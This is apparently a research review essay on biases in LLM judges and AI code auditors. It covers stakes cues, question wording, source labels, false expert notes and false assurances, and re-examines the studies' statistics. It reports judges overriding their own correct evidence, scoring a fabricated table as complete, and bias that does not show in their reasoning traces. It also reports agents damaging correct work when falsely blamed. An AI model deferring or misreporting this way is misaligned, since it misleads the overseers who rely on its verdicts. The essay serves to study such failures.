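A quarter of the responses were helpful and safe, a quarter were refusals, and a quarter were blatantly harmful. The rest were flawed in ways that a judge could reasonably overlook. One of these ambiguous responses presented dangerous reactions between household chemicals as general knowledge and left out the safety warnings.

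The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each judged every response under four versions of the instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The neutral version described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. The other three each added a consequence: retraining or decommissioning for low-scoring models, or deployment to millions of users for high-scoring ones.

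Gupta and colleagues expected the retraining sentence to make judges more lenient, the decommissioning sentence to make them more lenient still, and the deployment sentence to make them stricter. They report that all three judges instead became more lenient on average under all three sentences, with unsafe labels falling by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. They highlight that under the deployment sentence, the share of HarmBench's ambiguous responses that DeepSeek-R1 labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, a difference of about 15 responses out of 150.

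These results concern the consequences of a verdict rather than an operator's preferred answer, and a judge might have good reason to require more evidence before giving a verdict that would lead to a model being shut down.

### Recounting the shifts

To show that leniency was general, Gupta and colleagues divided the HarmBench and WildGuard results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, response type and consequence. They report that 58 cells had a shift of zero or below, which would be very unlikely if each cell were equally likely to fall on either side (p < 0.001). But that count includes cells with a shift of zero, which show no leniency, and some cells could not have shown any. Qwen never labelled a refusal unsafe on these two benchmarks under the neutral instructions, so no sentence could have made it more lenient towards refusals.

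The detailed results in the paper's appendix give 56 cells at or below zero, not 58, and ten of those are exactly zero.

| | More lenient | No change | Stricter | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 19 | 3 | 2 | −2.2 |
| Decommissioning | 15 | 3 | 6 | −1.3 |
| Deployment | 12 | 4 | 8 | −1.2 |
| All 72 cells | 46 | 10 | 16 | −1.6 |
| HarmBench only | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 |
| WildGuard only | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 |

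Of the 62 nonzero shifts, 46 were towards leniency. This imbalance would still be striking if the cells were independent, but each judge's neutral verdicts on a set of responses are the baseline for all three consequences. If a judge happened to flag unusually many responses in the neutral run, it would look lenient in all three comparisons.

The leniency also comes mostly from HarmBench. On WildGuard, the shifts were almost evenly split, and DeepSeek-R1 became stricter towards all four types of response under the deployment sentence.

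The average effect is also smaller than published. Gupta and colleagues describe their means as averages over both benchmarks, but averaging the appendix figures for each judge and consequence gives shifts of −0.3 to −2.6 points, not the published −2.2 to −3.5. Qwen's three published means match its results on HarmBench alone.

The count of 72 cells leaves out MT-Bench, where the rates of unsafe labels moved in both directions. Under every consequence sentence, all three judges labelled more of the MT-Bench refusals unsafe, although a refusal contains nothing harmful. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 55.0% to 66.3% under the decommissioning sentence. But for MT-Bench answers that contained errors, its rate fell from 73.8% to 61.3% under the deployment sentence, a larger drop than the one the paper presents as its peak. A general reluctance to label answers unsafe would have lowered both rates.

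On HarmBench, the judges seem to have become more reluctant to flag responses without becoming worse at telling ambiguous responses from safe ones. If a judge should flag the ambiguous responses and pass the helpful, safe ones, the retraining sentence raised the criterion, c, by 0.13 to 0.22 for the three judges and changed sensitivity, d', by no more than 0.07. The judges missed more ambiguous responses but wrongly flagged fewer safe ones. For example, Qwen flagged 7.3% of the safe responses instead of 10.0%.

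Even there, the stated consequence may not have caused the change in verdicts. Besides the consequence, each of the three longer prompts added a heading in capitals and a remark about the purpose of the evaluation. Gupta and colleagues did not include a placebo cue, such as an equally official-sounding note about where the results would be stored. On HarmBench, all three consequences tended to move verdicts in the same direction, although one was favourable to the model. Features the prompts shared, such as the heading and the remark, could explain this at least as well as the consequences.

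*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows why a placebo matters. It compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, with 20 trials of each. One told the judge it was impartial, and the other asked it to be fair and unbiased and gave it step-by-step instructions. Switching prompts changed how often verdicts flipped between trials and reversed the majority verdict on several questions.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* uses a design that can separate some of these effects. Judges score work with no background information, after learning that it is a revision, or after also learning the attempt number and the previous score. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much mentioning a revision alone affects the scores.

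Random variation is a particular concern for DeepSeek-R1, the source of the highlighted drop. Gupta and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0.6, which lets its answers vary between runs. They ran the other two judges at 0, which removes most of this variation. They report no second neutral run, so readers can't tell how much DeepSeek-R1's verdicts would have changed with the same prompt. They found that the five shifts they tested individually were statistically significant, but they chose those five for their size, and the largest of many noisy shifts tend to overstate the true effect.

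The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that some prompts about consequences make judges a few points more lenient on one benchmark, but weak evidence that judges in general respond to stakes this way.

### Searching the reasoning for the stakes

Because DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, Gupta and colleagues could check whether it mentioned the consequences. They used a program to search 4,560 reasoning traces for terms such as "retrain", "millions of users", "my score" and "I need to be careful", and found no matches. They conclude that the bias is implicit and that people who monitor a judge's reasoning would not detect it.

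A keyword search can miss a paraphrase. For example, none of the listed terms would match a judge's statement that a harsh verdict seemed unfair to the system under review. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could take the consequences into account without writing about them, and they treat their count as a lower bound.

The complete absence of matches is also surprising, because the list included the ordinary words "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and a few of these would probably appear by chance in thousands of passages about harmful requests. Reading a sample of the traces would show whether the search worked as intended. The number of traces is also uncertain, because the appendix reports only 3,460 judgments by DeepSeek-R1 under the consequence sentences, and most of the MT-Bench judgments are missing.

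Even a perfect search of the traces would reveal little about most of these judgments, because the verdict would have been the same without the cue and there was no influence to report. A more informative test would look only at responses whose verdicts changed consistently over repeated runs, and examine the reasons the judge gave for the new verdict.

### The same question put positively and negatively

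An operator can affect a judge's verdicts just by how they phrase the question, without mentioning stakes or results. Hwang and colleagues asked 14 judges whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. They asked similar pairs of questions about whether an answer was true, whether a sentence was grammatical and whether a response gave practical help with a prohibited goal. The four tasks used 3,300 items in total. A judge that says yes to one version of a question should say no to the other.

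All 14 judges contradicted themselves on some items. GPT-5-mini was the most consistent, contradicting itself on an average of 5.7% of items per task, about seven times the 0.8% that came from repeating identical questions. GPT-5 averaged 5.8%, and the largest open models from Meta and Alibaba averaged 7% to 8%. Small models did far worse, and one with a billion parameters contradicted itself on 66% of items.

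In one case, GPT-5 assessed a response to a request for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. It answered yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, and pointed to specific elements of the game's design. It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, this time explaining that the description was only generic. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version of the question.

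The contradiction rate overstates the effect on totals, because contradictions in opposite directions cancel. The net effect follows from another figure that Hwang and colleagues report, each judge's tendency to say yes. Let p₁₁ be the share of items on which a judge says yes to both versions, and p₀₀ the share on which it says no to both. Then:

tendency to say yes = (p₁₁ − p₀₀) / 2

verdict shift between the two wordings = p₁₁ − p₀₀

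The shift is therefore twice the tendency. GPT-5's tendency was −1.4 percentage points, so it found the property about 2.8 points less often when asked whether the property was present than when asked whether it was absent. A marketplace that asks "Does this listing comply?" instead of "Does this listing break the rules?" might unintentionally get a different number of violations.

Flipping the question doesn't show what causes the shift. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that each verdict in a yes-or-no question is tied to one answer word and one position. A single flip therefore cannot separate a bias towards a verdict from a bias towards a word or position. Some judges may also misread negatives. None of these explanations requires the judge to respond to someone's preference, and neither version of the question suggests one.

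Strong models can still be accurate judges overall. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models with several judge designs. The models averaged 96.5% accuracy when marking 600 answers as right or wrong, although the choice of design made some difference.

### Telling a judge that the work is already clean

Prompts can also state that someone has already settled the matter. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) tested such claims in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*. Code smells are signs of poor software design. The study asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, to rate the severity of four smells from none to critical, using 175 code samples for each smell.

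In the biased prompts, the user claimed that the code followed sound design principles, that it had passed an automatic check with no warnings, or that they were "100% confident" it was clean. In all three, the user then told the model to answer "none".

These prompts combine an asserted verdict with a direct order. The confident user also asks the model to "please confirm" that the smell is absent, which is close to stating a wish. But because the prompts include an order, the results are evidence only about conformity.

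Between 38% and 73% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, smell and prompt. These figures don't measure accuracy, as Qwen's results illustrate for Feature Envy, a smell in which code relies too heavily on data that belongs to another part of the program. Under all three biased prompts, Qwen returned "none" for every sample, which changed 127 of its 175 verdicts. The whole collection contained only 42 samples with Feature Envy, so at least 85 of the 127 changes corrected a false alarm. Returning "none" every time raised Qwen's accuracy from at most 51% to at least 76%, even though it no longer detected any real cases.

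Fahad and colleagues define the study's "false alignment rate" as the share of biased prompts that led to incorrect agreement, and report a rate of 100% for Qwen on Feature Envy. But most of these samples were clean, so most of the agreement was correct. The rate therefore appears to count every answer of "none", right or wrong.

The claim about the automatic check changed at least as many verdicts as either of the other claims, for every smell and both models. It also most resembles ordinary evidence. *FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes social pressure from sincere reasoning from a false premise in the question. A model that trusts a false test result may be reasoning sincerely, not trying to please the user. We can't tell which happened here because the prompt also orders the model to answer "none".

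Fahad and colleagues also tested an evidence-first prompt. It told the model to treat the user's comment as an unverified claim, look for features on a checklist and base its severity rating on how many it found. The share of changed verdicts fell to between 13% and 27% for three of the smells. For Data Class, a smell in which part of a program stores data but does little else, the share was still 46% for Qwen and 42% for Llama. Qwen found 39% of the real cases of Feature Envy with this prompt, compared with none under the biased prompts.

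The new prompt changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the evidence-first order alone. It also stopped presenting the user's claim as an instruction, and its counting rule set a new threshold for each severity rating. That rule could change verdicts even without a user comment, which may account for some of the remaining changes. Running the evidence-first prompt without a user comment would provide the missing baseline.

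### Labels that name a source

Researchers tested how labels affect model judges before they tested the effect of stakes. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated a 2018 experiment in which people coded statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Four models classified 200 statements as positive, neutral or negative. Each model was given every statement without a party name and with each of four party names, always in a fresh call.

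Attributing a statement to the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a negative label by 17.2 points. The human coders had reacted only to these two parties, while the language models also reacted to the two centrist ones. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers used the same type of statistical model for both groups, attributing a statement to the Greens raised positive codings by 46 points for the language models and 22 points for people.

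Some of this shift may be sensible, because a promise of a "modern and objective immigration policy" is vague and knowing who made it helps a reader interpret it. The shift is an error only if the researcher wants a label based on the words alone.

A label can also lead a judge to draw conclusions about the author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. Each model rated every statement once without a source and nine times with different attributions, for 192,000 ratings in all. Average agreement without a source was above 90%.

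Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The effect was strongest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, where agreement fell by 6.2% overall and by 24.4% on international politics. It rated one argument for Taiwanese independence 85% when the argument was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. This inference from the cue concerns what the supposed author ought to believe, not which rating the operator hopes to see.

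Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, compared several kinds of label. Six judges chose the better of two responses in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. In each pair, the two responses carried opposing labels, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and one dating the response to 1950. The researchers swapped the labels and measured how much the judges' choices shifted. Because this compares two opposing cues, the shift may be about twice as large as it would be against an unlabelled baseline.

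Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual explanations and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative texts. A factual explanation from 1950 might well be out of date, but the year is a much weaker reason to reject a story. Swapping the author's gender shifted choices by at most 6 points in either direction, which suggests that the large shifts came from the labels' content rather than their mere presence. Across all the labels, the average shift was 23 points for creative texts and 18 for factual ones. Like human assessors, judges seem to rely more on a cue when the merits of the work are less clear.

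Authority also had an effect. On factual explanations, GPT-4o's preference shifted by 18 points when the labels contrasted an expert with an unknown source, and by 7 points when they contrasted a human with one. These labels describe the author's standing and do not indicate which answer the operator prefers.

An appeal to authority can also lower an answer's score. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, inserted incorrect or irrelevant references to authorities into good answers. GPT-4o's average score for those answers fell from 9.12 to 3.94 out of 10. The references were part of the answers, so a judge could treat a bad one as a fault in the work. A judge has no such way to check a label that says an expert wrote the answer. The size of the drop is puzzling because Gao and colleagues say that they kept an altered answer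 only if GPT-4o had already given it at least 9.

Marioriyad and colleagues also checked whether judges mentioned the labels in their written reasons. The judges almost never mentioned the label that said whether a human or a machine had written a response. But on factual explanations, Gemma 3 mentioned the date label in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 did so in 57%. On creative texts, Gemma 3 never mentioned the date and Qwen3 did so in only 5% of its reasons. Whether a judge discloses a cue depends on the model, the cue and the task, so it is risky to generalise from DeepSeek-R1's apparent failure to mention stakes.

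A mention of a label also doesn't show how much the label mattered. Swapping the dates shifted Qwen3's choices on factual explanations by 32 points, and it often cited the dates in its reasons. It mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the same task, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. This difference was visible only in the paired verdicts, so an auditor who relied on the written reasons would have worried about ethnicity almost as much as about dates.

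## Experiments on judges that can check the evidence themselves

A text-only judge that receives a false note about an item can only weigh it against the text in the prompt. Developers increasingly give judges tools to open files, query a database or run tests before deciding. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines this kind of judge as one that builds its verdict from explicit checks. At least one check must gather evidence, verify a specific point or reassess an earlier judgment. An online marketplace could let its judge look up a product's safety certificate instead of relying on the seller's description. If the judge can look up the answer, a hint about the expected verdict should matter much less.

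In experiments, false hints still overturn many correct verdicts, even when the judge can check the evidence. Most of these hints contain a verdict or a factual claim, not an operator's preference.

### One false note from an expert

In November 2026, Brown and colleagues tested four judges on five sets of work by AI agents: reorganising files, updating databases, researching questions on the web, completing command-line tasks and fixing software bugs. Each judge saw a full record of the agent's actions and could inspect the results with tools. Separate automatic checks established whether the agent had succeeded.

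The researchers added a note to the judge's instructions saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite of the verdict the judge gave in most runs without the note.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
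| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Brown and colleagues summarise the harm as "up to 40%" of correct verdicts, which fits Opus 4.7's rate over all five datasets. Rates on single datasets ranged from 3% (Sonnet 4.6 on bug fixes) to 77% (Qwen on databases, 36 of 47 verdicts). Sonnet's accuracy barely changed, but only because its 78 harmful flips and 81 helpful ones nearly cancelled out.

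Sonnet looks the most resistant, but it produced the bug fixes and the command-line work itself and may have favoured them. Bug fixes make up about half of the items. When they are excluded, the note overturned 40% of Opus's correct verdicts, 39% of Qwen's, 20% of Sonnet's and 20% of GPT-OSS's.

All four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones. This suggests the evidence restrained them somewhat, but wrong verdicts probably cluster on hard items where the judge was less certain to begin with.

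The supposed expert was also wrong about three times in four, because its note always opposed a judge that was right 71% to 76% of the time. A judge that sees one item at a time cannot discover this error rate. Notes from a competent human reviewer would cause fewer harmful flips and more helpful ones.

Brown and colleagues' experiment shows that judges with tools are still susceptible, but they report no results for the same judges without tools, so it does not show whether tools reduce the effect. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, offer an indirect comparison. They gave five models tasks along with a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user, such as a mistaken guess about the cause of a bug. Averaged over the models, performance fell by 11% on exam questions answered in a single turn, and by 13% to 27% on five sets of tasks where the models could use tools. The tasks differ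 in other ways, and a bad suggestion can waste an agent's time as well as mislead it, but these results do not suggest that tools protect a model.

### How much of the effect is chance

Brown and colleagues can't tell whether a changed verdict came from the note or from ordinary variation between runs. The note always opposed the judge's own majority verdict, and a pass-or-fail verdict can only change to its opposite, so a random change looks exactly like deference. They argue that any change must come from the note because it opposed the majority, but ruling out chance would take a second set of uncued verdicts, and they report none.

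Judges' verdicts can vary substantially even when the input stays the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical comparisons, with settings meant to make their answers repeatable. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the dataset. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports about 14% for two other judges. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of a clinical agent in which 8.7% of repeated pairs ended in different actions. Three of the four judges in the expert-note experiment ran at a temperature of 0.7, which permits more variation than Ayyagari's setting of zero.

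Majority votes help. If a judge returns its less usual verdict with probability p on each run, the majority of three runs will be that verdict with probability:

3p² − 2p³

This is about 3% when p is 10% and 22% when p is 30%, so chance flips should be rare on clear items and common on close ones. In one of the cases that Brown and colleagues present in detail, the judge passed the work twice and failed it once before seeing any note.

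Liu and Gao (2026) ran into this problem in *Trusting the Tool*, their study of models that audit code. They considered counting flips from each model's first verdict but rejected this because changes to the prompt that didn't alter its content produced similar flip rates. This is regression to the mean, which affects any count that starts from items selected by their first verdict.

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in a different setting, an experiment on moral choices. When they repeated every uncued condition, the rates drifted by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, whereas short cues shifted the same rates by 12 to 18 points.

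A weaker cue can partly stand in for this control. Brown and colleagues also tried an offhand remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over every combination of judge and dataset, this remark flipped 11% of correct verdicts, while the expert's note flipped 31%. The researchers take the 11% as evidence that even a hedged comment sways a judge, but chance could explain much of it. Chance flips should be equally common under both cues, so they can account for at most 11 of the 31 percentage points, leaving an effect of at least 20 for the expert's note, unless the casual remark made judges less likely to change their verdicts.

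### What gives the note its force

To find out which features of the note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a finer task. It looked at failed runs and marked which of seven or nine types of error each one contained. The cue named every type on the list. The researchers measured how many of the remaining types the judge added after seeing the cue:

effect = (types marked with the cue − types marked without it) / (all types − types marked without it)

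If the judge marked two of seven types without the cue and five with it, the effect would be 3/5, or 60%.

| What varied | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|
| Claim | Statement that the errors are present: 65%; order to treat the run as already found to contain them: 46%; request to check for them: 22% to 24% |
| Source | Domain expert: 80%; reviewer: 69%; nobody named: 62%; automated checker: 54%; earlier model judge: 38% |
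| Confidence | "Definitely": 62%; "likely": 41%; "appearing to": 35%; "possibly": 22% |
| Position | Standing instructions: 77%; final user message: 66%; one of the messages in the agent's record: 43% |

The judge responded much more strongly to a statement that errors were present than to a request to look for them. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo cue of the same length, so mentioning an authority is not enough to sway the judge. Naming a machine as the source made the claim less persuasive than naming nobody, which is mildly reassuring for companies whose judges see the label from a cheaper first screening.

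A false claim did the most damage when it appeared in the operator's standing instructions. It did less damage in the agent's record, where scattering it through 25 messages had about the same effect as inserting it once.

The experiment had no answer key for the types of error, and every run had failed, so some of the added marks may have been correct. It also used only one judge, and none of its cues expressed a wish for a particular result. A stated hope for few violations makes no factual claim about any item, so these results suggest that it would influence a judge less than an asserted verdict would, but the experiment did not test this.

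### From a correct finding to a wrong verdict

One of the agents had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a cue, the judge counted the new rows, checked their ID numbers and required fields, compared some rows with the source data, and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99.

The researchers then gave the judge the same work with a note that an expert had verified that the agent "DEFINITELY did NOT succeed". The judge ran similar checks and again found all 200 rows. It called the database evidence clear, went back to reconcile it with the expert's claim, and found nothing wrong. It then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and failed the work with a confidence of 0.7. Its list of evidence included the expert's statement alongside the database queries that contradicted it.

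Brown and colleagues use "over-trust" for cases in which the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then overrides it. They separate this from hallucination, in which the judge invents evidence or a requirement, and under-investigation, in which it stops at the first sign that the cue is right. Three language models compared each cued run with its uncued counterpart and voted on which type of failure it showed. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's, while GPT-OSS and Qwen had a more even mix of the three types.

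A judge can over-trust a cue without openly deferring to it. In a web research task, an answer cited a Wikipedia page in a footnote without giving its URL. The judge accepted the footnote in all three uncued runs but failed the answer in all three cued runs, partly because the URL was missing. It had the same facts in every run but applied a stricter standard in the cued ones, which is a change of criterion in signal detection terms.

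Hallucination and under-investigation look different in a judge's record of its work. In a file-sorting task, the cued judge confirmed that all nine files were in the right folders. It then concluded that the agent had worked on a backup copy and that the real folder must be unsorted, although its own check had shown that the sorted folder was the one under review. In another task, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 instead. The uncued judge compared the two tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When a note said that the work was complete, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real table and gave a score of 95.

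A judge may investigate more and still defer. Both Claude judges had more harmful flips in runs where they took more turns (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the other two had fewer. But the researchers did not control how long the judges investigated, so difficult items could have caused both the extra turns and the less stable verdicts.

To check the classification, three people independently labeled 97 harmful flips without seeing the models' labels. By majority, they labeled 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The models' labels matched theirs in 74% of cases, a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements involved hallucination, a label the models used 26 times and the people 9 times. The people labeled 12 of those 26 cases over-trust, so the published shares may understate over-trust.

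One figure in this check must be wrong. Brown and colleagues report that the models identified 53 of 59 cases of over-trust, but 73% of 97 is 71, not 59. The 53 cases the models identified and the 12 they labelled as hallucination also add up to 65, which is more than 59.

The human check covers only verdicts on whether a task succeeded, while the shares of 67% and 75% also include judgments such as the quality of the agent's reasoning. Coders also had to assign each flip to one of three types, all of which treat the cue as the cause, so they could not record that a borderline verdict had simply come out differently.

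Similar behaviour appears in agents that act on their conclusions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents were falsely blamed for faults in correct work. The worst of 14 models damaged the work in 60% of runs, and stronger models often did so after finding evidence that supported the work. The agents could not reach the systems containing the facts that would have settled the matter, so they had more reason for doubt than a judge that has just counted 200 rows.

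### False assurances and false alarms

The expert's note gave an overall verdict with no details that a judge could check. Specific claims are easier to test. In October 2026, Liu and Gao reported a study in which models looked for security flaws in C and C++ functions with the help of notes from an automatic code analyser. The models had no tools, but they could refute any false note by reading the code in the prompt.

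The researchers started with 916 pairs of functions, each containing a vulnerable version and the developers' fixed version. For some of the vulnerable versions, they wrote false assurances that a missing safety check was present. One cited line 12 as the check, but that line only returned −1. For some of the fixed versions, they wrote false alarms that a check was missing or did not protect the code. They compared both with true notes about the same operations, so that the presence of a note could not explain the difference. The study covered 16,572 audits across 11 configurations, each a model with or without step-by-step reasoning.

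DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False assurances also lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of the seven models added later. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. With them, the DeepSeek model cleared more of the fixed functions, 79% instead of 67%, because it examined the suspicious line and found the check there.

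Part of the damage may come from losing a useful hint, because the false assurance replaced true notes describing the real gap in the vulnerable function. But relevant true notes had raised the DeepSeek model's detection by only about six points over no notes, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Accuracy can also make a model look resistant when it is only inclined to flag everything, since a false alarm can't push such a model much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far verdicts moved towards the claim in each kind of note:

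assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for fixed functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If false notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry near zero. Across the seven added models, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06, giving a mean asymmetry of +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24; figures differ slightly due to rounding). Six of the seven had a positive asymmetry. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged 79% of functions even with true notes, and neither kind of false note affected it.

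The researchers devised the measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, then fixed their prediction and analysis before running the other seven. They published the record of this only after collecting the data, so outsiders cannot verify the order of events.

Models seem to accept assurances mostly because they don't check them. During an audit, the DeepSeek chat model's answers disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked separately to check each claim, the model refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognise a false assurance when it checked. Liu and Gao also tested this separate check as a safeguard.

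However, it also rejected 45% of the true warnings in the same exercise, compared with 2% of the true assurances. Some of its resistance to false alarms was therefore a general tendency to reject alarms, which would be harmful when the alarm is right.

### Context that reveals what the operator would find convenient

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) also had models audit code they could read for themselves, but varied the context instead of the technical notes. Eight models saw the same code with a reassuring or an alarming remark about its author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier analysis. Switching between the reassuring and alarming versions changed the detection rate by an average of 33% for remarks about purpose, 24% for earlier results and 18% for authorship, relative to the rate with no remark.

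One remark about the task's purpose was that correctly identifying safe code "keeps the development pipeline running smoothly" and prevents delays from false alarms. This comes closer to expressing an operator's hope than anything in the other two studies. On C and C++ code, the remark lowered detection of flaws by an average of 25 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. A matching remark about the damage a missed flaw could cause changed detection by only 0.2 points, perhaps because models already associate security reviews with that danger.

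This drop is much larger than the shifts of a few points that Gupta and colleagues found when they told judges what would happen to the model under review. The remark about delays describes a problem for the operator, who could easily write it without meaning to ask for leniency. It is also close to a legitimate instruction, since a team may well want fewer false alarms. But it sets no threshold, so the judge decides how many missed flaws to accept in exchange for fewer delays.

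False alarms fell almost as much as detection did. Across all models and cues, a one-point change in detection came with a 0.99-point change in false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the cues make models more or less willing to flag code without changing how well they tell good code from bad.

The conclusion is plausible, but these data are a weak test of it. Half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of the functions that the models flagged were vulnerable, so the models flagged vulnerable and fixed code at nearly the same rate. Because their sensitivity was already close to zero, a cue could hardly reduce it, and detections and false alarms had to rise or fall together. A cue might still reduce the sensitivity of a judge that is good at the task.

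Models were again more susceptible where the answer was less obvious. Reversing the reported result of an earlier analysis shifted detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that require reasoning about how a program behaves, and by 10 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Some models also went against the cue. When told that an earlier analysis had marked the code as vulnerable, GPT-5.2 had a detection rate 9 points lower than with a neutral prompt. Orne suspected that people react this way to a hint that is too obvious.

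### Whether severe or lenient cues are stronger

An operator might signal that they hope a judge will find faults, or that they hope it will find none. The studies disagree about which signal affects judgments more.

| Experiment | Cue that the work is faulty | Cue that the work is sound | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, all datasets except bug fixes | Overturned 28% to 61% of correct passes | Overturned 5% to 34% of correct fails | No note |
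| Brown and colleagues, bug fixes | Overturned 21% of correct passes | Overturned 36% of correct fails | No note |
| Liu and Gao, seven added models | Moved verdicts 6 points away from the cue | Moved verdicts 11 points towards the cue | True notes |
| Shahriar and colleagues, explicit earlier verdict | Moved detection 8 points | Moved detection 11 points | Neutral prompt |
| Shahriar and colleagues, result of earlier checks | Moved detection 8 points | Moved detection 4 points | Neutral prompt |

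The figures from Shahriar and colleagues are averages for five models that generally followed the cue. Their two rows differ only in the wording of the cue. Telling the models that an analysis had marked the code "SAFE" reduced detection much more than telling them the code had passed its checks, while the alarming version was equally effective with either wording.

The differences make more sense if we consider what a judge must do to refute each cue. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the expert claimed either that the agent had missed some requirement, without saying which, or that it had met them all. To refute the first claim, the judge must confirm every requirement, and in an open-ended task it can nearly always find something to quibble with, such as the missing web address. To refute the second, it needs only one clear failure. In Liu and Gao's study, the negative claim was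 the easier one to refute. The code auditors could refute an alarm about a missing check by finding the check, but to reject an assurance they had to establish that nothing protected the operation.

Bug fixes fit this account too. Passing tests are direct evidence against a vague claim that a fix failed. But when a fix is wrong, the record often still contains tests that the agent ran and passed, which seem to support a false claim that the fix worked.

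No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and Liu and Gao's results support it only in part. When asked, their model refuted individual alarms and assurances about equally often. But it refuted all the false claims about a function in 48 of 57 cases when the claims were alarms and in only 36 of 57 when they were assurances, which suggests that assurances were somewhat harder to reject completely.

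The baselines also differ. Liu and Gao replaced a true note with a false one, while Brown and colleagues added a note where there had been none and counted only verdicts that had been correct without it. If a judge's correct passes are less stable than its correct fails, chance alone would make severe cues look stronger.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in two of the studies and usually responded more to claims of fault. An explicit earlier verdict of "VULNERABLE" raised its detection rate by about 16 points, and "SAFE" lowered it by 12. As a judge with tools, it gave up 29% of its correct passes and 12% of its correct fails when bug fixes were excluded, but the two rates were about equal when they were included.

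The marketplace therefore cannot assume that a judge that resists one kind of hint will resist the other. A vague warning that something is wrong with a listing could make the judge keep looking until it finds a fault, while a specific assurance that someone has already checked the seller's certificate could keep it from looking at the certificate.

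## Experiments on AI analysts whose client hopes for a result

A data analyst has more to decide than a judge that checks listings, which applies somebody else's rules to one item at a time. Suppose the online marketplace sends its sellers a new warning and asks an AI agent to use its records to find out whether violations fell. The agent must choose which violations to count, which sellers to leave out, which months to compare and which statistical model to use. Statisticians call each combination of these choices a specification. After making them, the agent gives its verdict on whether the data support the hypothesis.

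Analysts with no stake in the answer can still disagree. As Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 29 research teams once used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. By convention, a result is significant if data with no real effect would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. An analyst who tries k independent specifications on data with no real effect will find at least one significant result with probability:

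1 − 0.95^k

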